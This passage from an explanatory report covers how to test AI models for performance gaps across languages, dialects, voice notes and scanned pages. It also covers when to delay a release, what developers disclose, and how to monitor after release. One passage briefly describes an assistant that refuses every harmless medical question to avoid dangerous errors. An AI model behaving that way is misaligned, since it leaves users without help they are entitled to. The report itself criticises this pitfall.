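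*SEA-HELM Audio* (Adila, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared typed questions with questions in generated speech, using the same language model and marking program for both. With speech, scores were 9 to 18.5 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 20 to 40 points lower on following detailed instructions. A single misheard word can change an instruction such as "use exactly three sentences".

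Surprisingly, scores fell more in English than in Chinese when the multiple-choice questions were read aloud. The Chinese version used Chinese words instead of the option labels A to D. Spoken English letters are easy to confuse, so part of the difference may come from the labels rather than the languages.

In *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks*, a study of spoken Arabic in which one of the forms is missing, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models a picture and a spoken question with three possible answers.

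| System | English | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, direct audio | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, transcript first | 85.6% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct audio | 97.4% | 78.0% |
| Chirp 3 transcript, then Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.0% | 92.0% |

The two Gemma rows use the same model, so they are good evidence that transcribing first helps this model in MSA. The two Gemini rows differ in both method and language model, and either could explain the higher MSA score.

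AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that Gemma can recognize spoken MSA but has difficulty combining the sound with the picture. However, its transcripts had more errors than those of the two other recognizers they compared. They also didn't test Gemma with the correct text of the questions, so their results don't show how many of its mistakes came from the transcripts and how many from the picture or the question.

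### Where does a scanned page go wrong?

The same method works for documents. Here, customers ask questions about a leaflet, and the scores are again invented.

| What the assistant receives | English | Arabic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text, typed by a person | 92% | 89% | 3 points |
| Clean scan | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Photograph | 88% | 71% | 17 points |
| Text that an OCR program extracts from the photograph | 81% | 73% | 8 points |

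Most of the 17-point gap appears only with photographs, so advising customers to retake a blurred picture might help more than changing the language model. The gap in the last row is smaller than the gap for photographs, but mainly because OCR makes the English answers worse. It improves the Arabic score by only 2 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose OCR, even though it hurts English speakers more than it helps Arabic speakers.

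Correct text is a good baseline for a leaflet but not for a chart. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, on several forms of the same pages. On questions about charts, the model scored 19% with extracted text and 46% when it also received the page image. On questions about tables, it scored 48% with or without the image. The tester should therefore report results for text, tables and charts separately.

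With a long document, the assistant has to find the right page before it can read it. In the same study, leaving out one of the pages needed for an answer reduced accuracy from 39% to 19% or less. Keeping all the needed pages but adding up to 18 others reduced it from 54% to 43%. A tester can first supply only the needed pages, then the whole file. If the Arabic score then falls much more than the English one, difficulty finding the right pages is a likely cause.

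## What result should delay a release, and what can then be fixed?

A company should delay a release if some group of users would get answers too unreliable for what they need. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, it should also delay if the test is too small to rule out that level of unreliability. A small gap between two average scores is a weaker reason for delay, because it may be due to chance and the company can close it by making the English version worse.

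### Is a 3-point gap real?

Suppose a system gets 90% of 1,000 questions right in English and 87% of the same questions right in Arabic. A different set of questions would give slightly different scores, so the 3-point gap needs a margin of error. With the usual 95% margin, the range around the measured gap would include the true gap in about 95 out of 100 such tests.

If the English and Arabic questions were two separate samples, the margin would be

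margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. In this case,

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/1,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

But this is a parallel test, so the tester also knows how the system did on both versions of each question.

| | Right in Arabic | Wrong in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 850 | 50 |
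| Wrong in English | 20 | 80 |

The 930 questions with the same result in both languages don't affect the gap. Only the other 70 do, so the margin depends mainly on them. If b is the number right only in English, c the number right only in Arabic and n the number of questions, then

gap = (b − c)/n = (50 − 20)/1,000 = 3 points

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 1.96 × √(70 − 0.9)/1,000 = 1.6 points

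The table compares this result with a test of 200 questions that has the same percentages.

| Test | Margin | Range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, paired | 1.6 points | 1.4 to 4.6 points |
| 1,000 questions in each language, unpaired | 2.8 points | 0.2 to 5.8 points |
| 200 questions, paired | 3.6 points | −0.6 to 6.6 points |
| 200 questions in each language, unpaired | 6.2 points | −3.2 to 9.2 points |

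With 200 questions, a tester can't distinguish the 3-point gap from chance, but the unpaired result would also fit a true gap of 9 points.

It is better to work out the number of questions before testing. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, a tester would need about 600 paired questions if the two versions disagreed as often as they do here. Without pairing, the tester would need about 1,800 questions in each language.

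Pairing helps less when the two results are only weakly correlated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares how often a model gave unsafe answers in real conversations with how often it did so when it answered the same conversations again. Pairing made little difference to the margins of error, probably because unsafe answers are rare and seldom occur both times.

These formulas also assume that each question is independent evidence. If 20 people recorded 50 questions each, the test has 1,000 recordings but only 20 voices, so one unusual speaker can change the result. The tester should then calculate how much the gap varies between speakers. Similarly, if several questions are about the same leaflet, the tester should calculate how much the gap varies between leaflets.

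### What an average hides

Suppose a phone company tests an assistant in three languages or dialects and with three types of input. The scores and the shares of requests are invented.

| | Typed | Voice note | Photographed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% (40% of requests) | 92% (10%) | 91% (5%) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 91% (20%) | 84% (10%) | 82% (3%) |
| Iraqi Arabic | 88% (6%) | 61% (4%) | 78% (2%) |

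The average score, weighted by use, is 90%. Iraqis who send voice notes get a wrong answer almost four times in ten, but these notes make up only 4% of requests. If their score fell by another 20 points, the average would drop by less than one point.

The company has to look at each combination of language and input type, because reporting by only one of them also fails to reveal the problem. Iraqi Arabic averages 77% and voice notes average 84%, both far above 61%.

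An average across languages can hide a large gap or a decline in one of them. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average gap with English on the Global-MMLU exam is 4.4 points, but the gap in Igbo is 16.2 points. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average score over all 42 languages rose from 87.9% to 88.7% and the Yoruba score rose by 7 points, but the Igbo score fell from 77.9% to 76.7%. Sonnet 4.5 had a much tighter limit on how long it could reason, which may explain some of the average improvement.

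Comparing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares eight groups with English and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 34%, assuming the comparisons are independent. A borderline result in one group should therefore lead to a second test with new questions before it delays a release. The 61% in the table isn't borderline, unless the company tested only a handful of voice notes.

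### A minimum score for each group

One possible rule would require every group to reach a fixed score, such as 85%. This protects people directly, since a customer in Basra needs a correct answer however well the assistant scores in English. It also prevents good results for a large group from offsetting bad ones for a small group.

But 85% is hard to justify in general. Depending on the test, it may be too lenient or impossible to reach, and the tests may not be equally hard in every language. A reasonable way to choose the number is to measure how often customers get correct answers now. If staff at the phone company's call centre answer correctly 85% of the time, an assistant that does worse would lower the quality of the service.

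The company also has to decide whether the minimum applies to the measured score or to the low end of its range. In the example with 1,000 questions, the Arabic score of 87% has a margin of 2.1 points, so its range starts at 84.9%. The system passes on the measured score but narrowly fails on the low end. The company should decide which to use before anyone sees the results, because afterwards there will be pressure to choose whichever one allows the release.

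### A maximum gap

Another rule limits the difference between groups, for example to 5 points. A system that scores 99% in English and 86% in Arabic would fail this rule, even though it would pass a minimum of 85%. Unusually hard questions also don't matter much in a parallel test, because they are hard in both languages.

This rule should apply to the high end of the range. Otherwise a company could pass by testing too few questions to establish a gap. With 1,000 paired questions, the range in the example ends at 4.6 points, so the system passes. With 200, it ends at 6.6 points, so the system fails until the company tests more.

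The serious objection to a maximum gap is that a company can meet it by making English worse. If Arabic scores 87% and English falls from 90% to 87%, the gap disappears but no Arabic speaker is better off. Companies are unlikely to do this on purpose, but they might choose the wrong model. On MILU, an exam in ten Indian languages and English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 both average 89.4% across the Indian languages. Sonnet's average gap with English is 2.3 points and Opus's is 2.7, only because Opus does slightly better in English. A rule based on the gap would favour Sonnet, although Sonnet serves speakers of the Indian languages no better.

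A performance gap is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a reason to block a release. If a company does let a gap block a release, it should also require that no group score clearly lower than with the current version.

### Stricter limits for medical and legal use

A wrong opening time wastes someone's trip to the pharmacy, but a wrong dose can put them in hospital. An average gives both errors equal weight, so it makes sense to count dangerous errors separately and allow far fewer of them.

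Proving that dangerous errors are rare takes a lot of testing. If reviewers find none in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about

3/n

with 95% confidence. After 300 Iraqi answers without a dangerous error, the rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, the reviewers would have to read about 3,000 answers. Few companies will pay for that in every dialect, so it may be cheaper to keep the assistant away from doses altogether and connect those customers to a pharmacist.

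Strict limits on dangerous errors can also do harm. An assistant that refuses every medical question makes no dangerous errors, but an Iraqi customer may then ask a worse source. The company should also limit refusals of harmless questions, and check that the assistant meets both limits in each language.

A failure in one group doesn't have to delay the whole product. The phone company could release everything except support for Iraqi voice notes, and ask those customers to type or to speak to a member of staff. But it might then never add the missing feature, because 4% of requests may be too few to make it a priority. The decision to release should therefore include a date and a budget for the fix.

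For most products, the best combination is a minimum score for each group, a separate limit on dangerous errors, and a ban on making any group clearly worse off. This lets companies improve English first, which some people will consider unfair, but it doesn't reward them for holding English back.

### What developers disclose

Customers and outside researchers can't apply any of these rules without results for each group. The system cards that developers publish with new models include few such results. The table covers the Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 cards, as well as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

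| Model and month in 2026 | Results by language | Speech | Images and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February | 12 low-resource and 10 Indian languages separately; Arabic only in an average | No section | Charts and exam questions with pictures |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Averages only, for three exams | No section | Charts and documents |
| GPT-5.6, July | No section | No section | Pictures, but only to test for unsafe answers |
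| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Averages only, for two exams | No section | Charts and documents |

The card for Sonnet 4.6, the most detailed of the three Anthropic cards, combines Arabic with 14 other languages into one score of 91.0%. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a separate score for Arabic, based on typed exam questions. None of the multilingual exams in the three cards uses speech or scanned pages.

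The Opus 5 card adds a useful native test called INCLUDE, with questions from local school and professional exams in 44 languages. But the card gives only an average, and the Fable 5.1 card drops the test.

OpenAI used to report more. Its GPT-4o card covered accents and African languages. According to *GPT-5*, an article in the language-industry magazine MultiLingual, the GPT-5 card included multilingual exam results, some slightly below those of older models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the image tests again check whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests, but not how well it reads a page.

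Safety results need the same breakdown. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 with single harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, and judged 99.38% of the responses harmless overall. The failure rate in one language could still be 4.3%, if each language had an equal share of the requests and all the failures were in that language.

Anthropic must have the individual scores, because it calculated the averages from them, so publishing them in an appendix with their margins of error would take little extra work. There is also a case for publishing averages, because readers can easily make too much of small differences in a table of 42 scores, and most of the scores are now close together.

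### Does the law require testing by language?

The main laws on AI address related matters but set no limit on the performance gap between languages. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to state which languages each new model supports and what types of output it produces. Developers can comply without publishing a score for any language.

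The 2026 system cards contain statements of this kind. Anthropic writes that Claude is multilingual and produces only text, and that "output quality varies by language". OpenAI links to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports. An Arabic speaker cannot learn from either statement how good the answers will be.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. Article 10 requires providers to use test data that suits the people and setting the system is meant for. Article 13 requires the instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system works for specific groups. Neither article mentions language, but a provider could hardly meet these requirements by testing only in English if many of the people affected speak Arabic.

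These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a company needs to check which date applies to its type of system. An ordinary chat assistant isn't high-risk just because it answers in several languages.

Rules for a single sector can be more specific. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. The rule protects patients who receive those translations, but it doesn't require anyone to test an assistant before release.

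### Changing the model or the question

When a group fails, letting the model reason for longer is usually the first remedy to try because it is the cheapest. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU at the highest effort setting than with reasoning switched off. That gain is an average over all the languages, so it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed. Longer reasoning also costs money and makes users wait.

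A model can have a small gap without using more reasoning, though. GPT-5.2 Pro had a smaller average gap than Sonnet 4.6, at 3.1 points compared with 4.4, even though it typically used fewer reasoning tokens on a sample of 100 English questions (127 compared with 246).

Anthropic also advises developers to state the reply language in the instructions sent with every request, instead of letting Claude infer it. This should prevent replies in the wrong language, but Anthropic reports no measurement of the effect. Naming the dialect may not improve the answers themselves, since it lowered scores by about 2 points in Altakrori and colleagues' test of five Arabic dialects.

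Translating the request into English first can lower scores, even though English is usually the model's strongest language. In the Telugu study by Akkiraju and colleagues, machine translation of the transcripts lowered scores, but human translation of the original questions hardly did. The loss therefore probably came from the translation software and the transcription errors in its input.

Translation software can misread Arabic in many ways. It has to choose one reading of a word written without vowel marks, and it may confuse the Iraqi word for "many" with a similar MSA word. The language model then receives a clear English sentence that doesn't show the translation was uncertain. If a developer does translate the input, the model should receive the original as well.

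Rewriting dialect into the standard form of the same language may be a better option, since it helped in the Swiss German test by Blaschke and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit for a large assistant in Arabic.

### Regional models and more dialect data

Switching to a model built for a region may not close a regional gap. In the Egyptian and Iraqi text tests, such models did only slightly better than general models of similar size, or did worse. A regional model can still be worth using if it is cheaper or writes more natural dialect, which multiple-choice exams don't measure.

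The evidence is more encouraging for speech, where Sada-ASR made fewer errors in Egyptian Arabic than the general recognizers. The company that sells Sada-ASR ran that test, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with recordings of its own customers.

More training text helps a model learn facts, but the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues suggests that the text's content matters too. A pharmacy chain would probably gain more from a few thousand real Iraqi questions about medicines than from a much larger collection of football comments.

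Such data is slow to collect, so it can help the next version but not a release planned for next week. Interface fixes, such as setting the text direction correctly, can be ready much sooner.

### A second reader for difficult pages

The best OCR service varied by page type in the October 2026 comparison by Alsubhi and colleagues. Of the three cloud services, Google Document AI did best on English print, Azure on Arabic tables and Datalab on Arabic manuscripts. If an archive had equal amounts of these three types, Azure would be the best single choice, with an average error rate of 18.8%. Sending each type to its best service would reduce the average to 14.4%.

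The real saving would be smaller because the winners in this calculation were chosen after the results were known, and because the software would sometimes misidentify the type of page. The error rates for manuscripts are also uncertain.

A company can also have two systems read every important page and send it to a person when the systems disagree about a name or a number. This costs twice as much, and it fails when both systems make the same mistake. But it can catch a wrong but plausible word that a user would never question.

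### Asking the user to confirm

For voice notes, the assistant can show the transcript and ask whether it is right. The Telugu results suggest that this would help only a little on average. Even correcting the better transcripts perfectly would recover 0.23 points out of 5, and most users would be checking a transcript that had not made the answer worse.

It makes more sense to ask users to confirm only the words that matter. A pharmacy assistant might reply, "You asked about 50 milligrams, is that right?" It could read the question aloud for customers who don't read well. People tend to press "yes" without looking, so a company should put deliberate errors in some of the transcripts and count how many users notice.

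After any of these fixes, the tester needs new questions. Developers who have spent weeks studying the failures on the old questions will have fixed those particular failures, so a retest on the same questions will overstate how much the product has improved.

### Telling users which languages were tested

If a gap remains, users should at least know about it. Current language lists may confuse them. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists the menu languages, and Arabic isn't one of them, although people can chat with Claude in any language and voice mode has a separate language setting. A user could easily mistake this for a list of the languages Claude handles well and wrongly conclude that it doesn't handle Arabic well.

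A useful notice would state which combination of dialect and input type was tested and when, for example, "We tested typed Egyptian Arabic in November 2026. We have not tested Iraqi voice notes." It should be in the user's own language and appear where the user starts recording a voice note, since few people read a system card before asking about a medicine. A notice doesn't improve the answers, so it isn't enough when the assistant exceeds the limit on dangerous errors for a group of users.

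### Monitoring after release

Scores can change after release because the developer updates the model or because people start asking different questions. The test can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. A company that buys access to a model should keep a fixed set of questions for each group and rerun it whenever the model or its settings change.

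Real conversations can reveal problems that a fixed test misses. Before releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and used software to label the unsafe replies. A developer can use this method to compare two versions of a model on what people actually ask.

OpenAI left out conversations with more than one type of input, however, so it can learn little from the forecasts about voice notes or photographs. It also drew the conversations at random, which gives small languages a small share of the sample. It expected harassment in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a language with a 1% share of a million sampled replies would have 10,000 replies and, on average, fewer than one case of harassment. Even a rate three times as high could go unnoticed. To monitor such a language,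 a developer has to deliberately sample more of its conversations.

Anthropic compared Claude's values across languages using anonymised real conversations from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. The study left out speakers of less common languages, who are probably at greater risk of bad answers, and it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

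A smaller company could instead have native speakers grade 200 answers from each group every month, with personal details removed. At a score of 88%, the margin of error is 4.5 points, so this check would reveal a sharp drop but not a slow decline. Combining three months of grades reduces the margin to 2.6 points. If a group's score falls below the minimum required at release, the company should return to the earlier version or switch off that type of input until it finds the cause.

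The company can also count how often people repeat a question, correct a transcript, switch to English or ask for a member of staff. It should compare each group's figures with that group's figures from earlier months. Egyptians and Iraqis may differ in how readily they complain, so a difference between the two groups is weak evidence that the assistant works worse for one of them.

Some customers will leave without complaining. If Iraqi voice notes fall from 9% of requests to 4%, the recorded error rate may improve, because the speakers with the highest error rates have stopped using the recognizer. The reason they left won't be in the logs, so someone has to call a few of them and ask.
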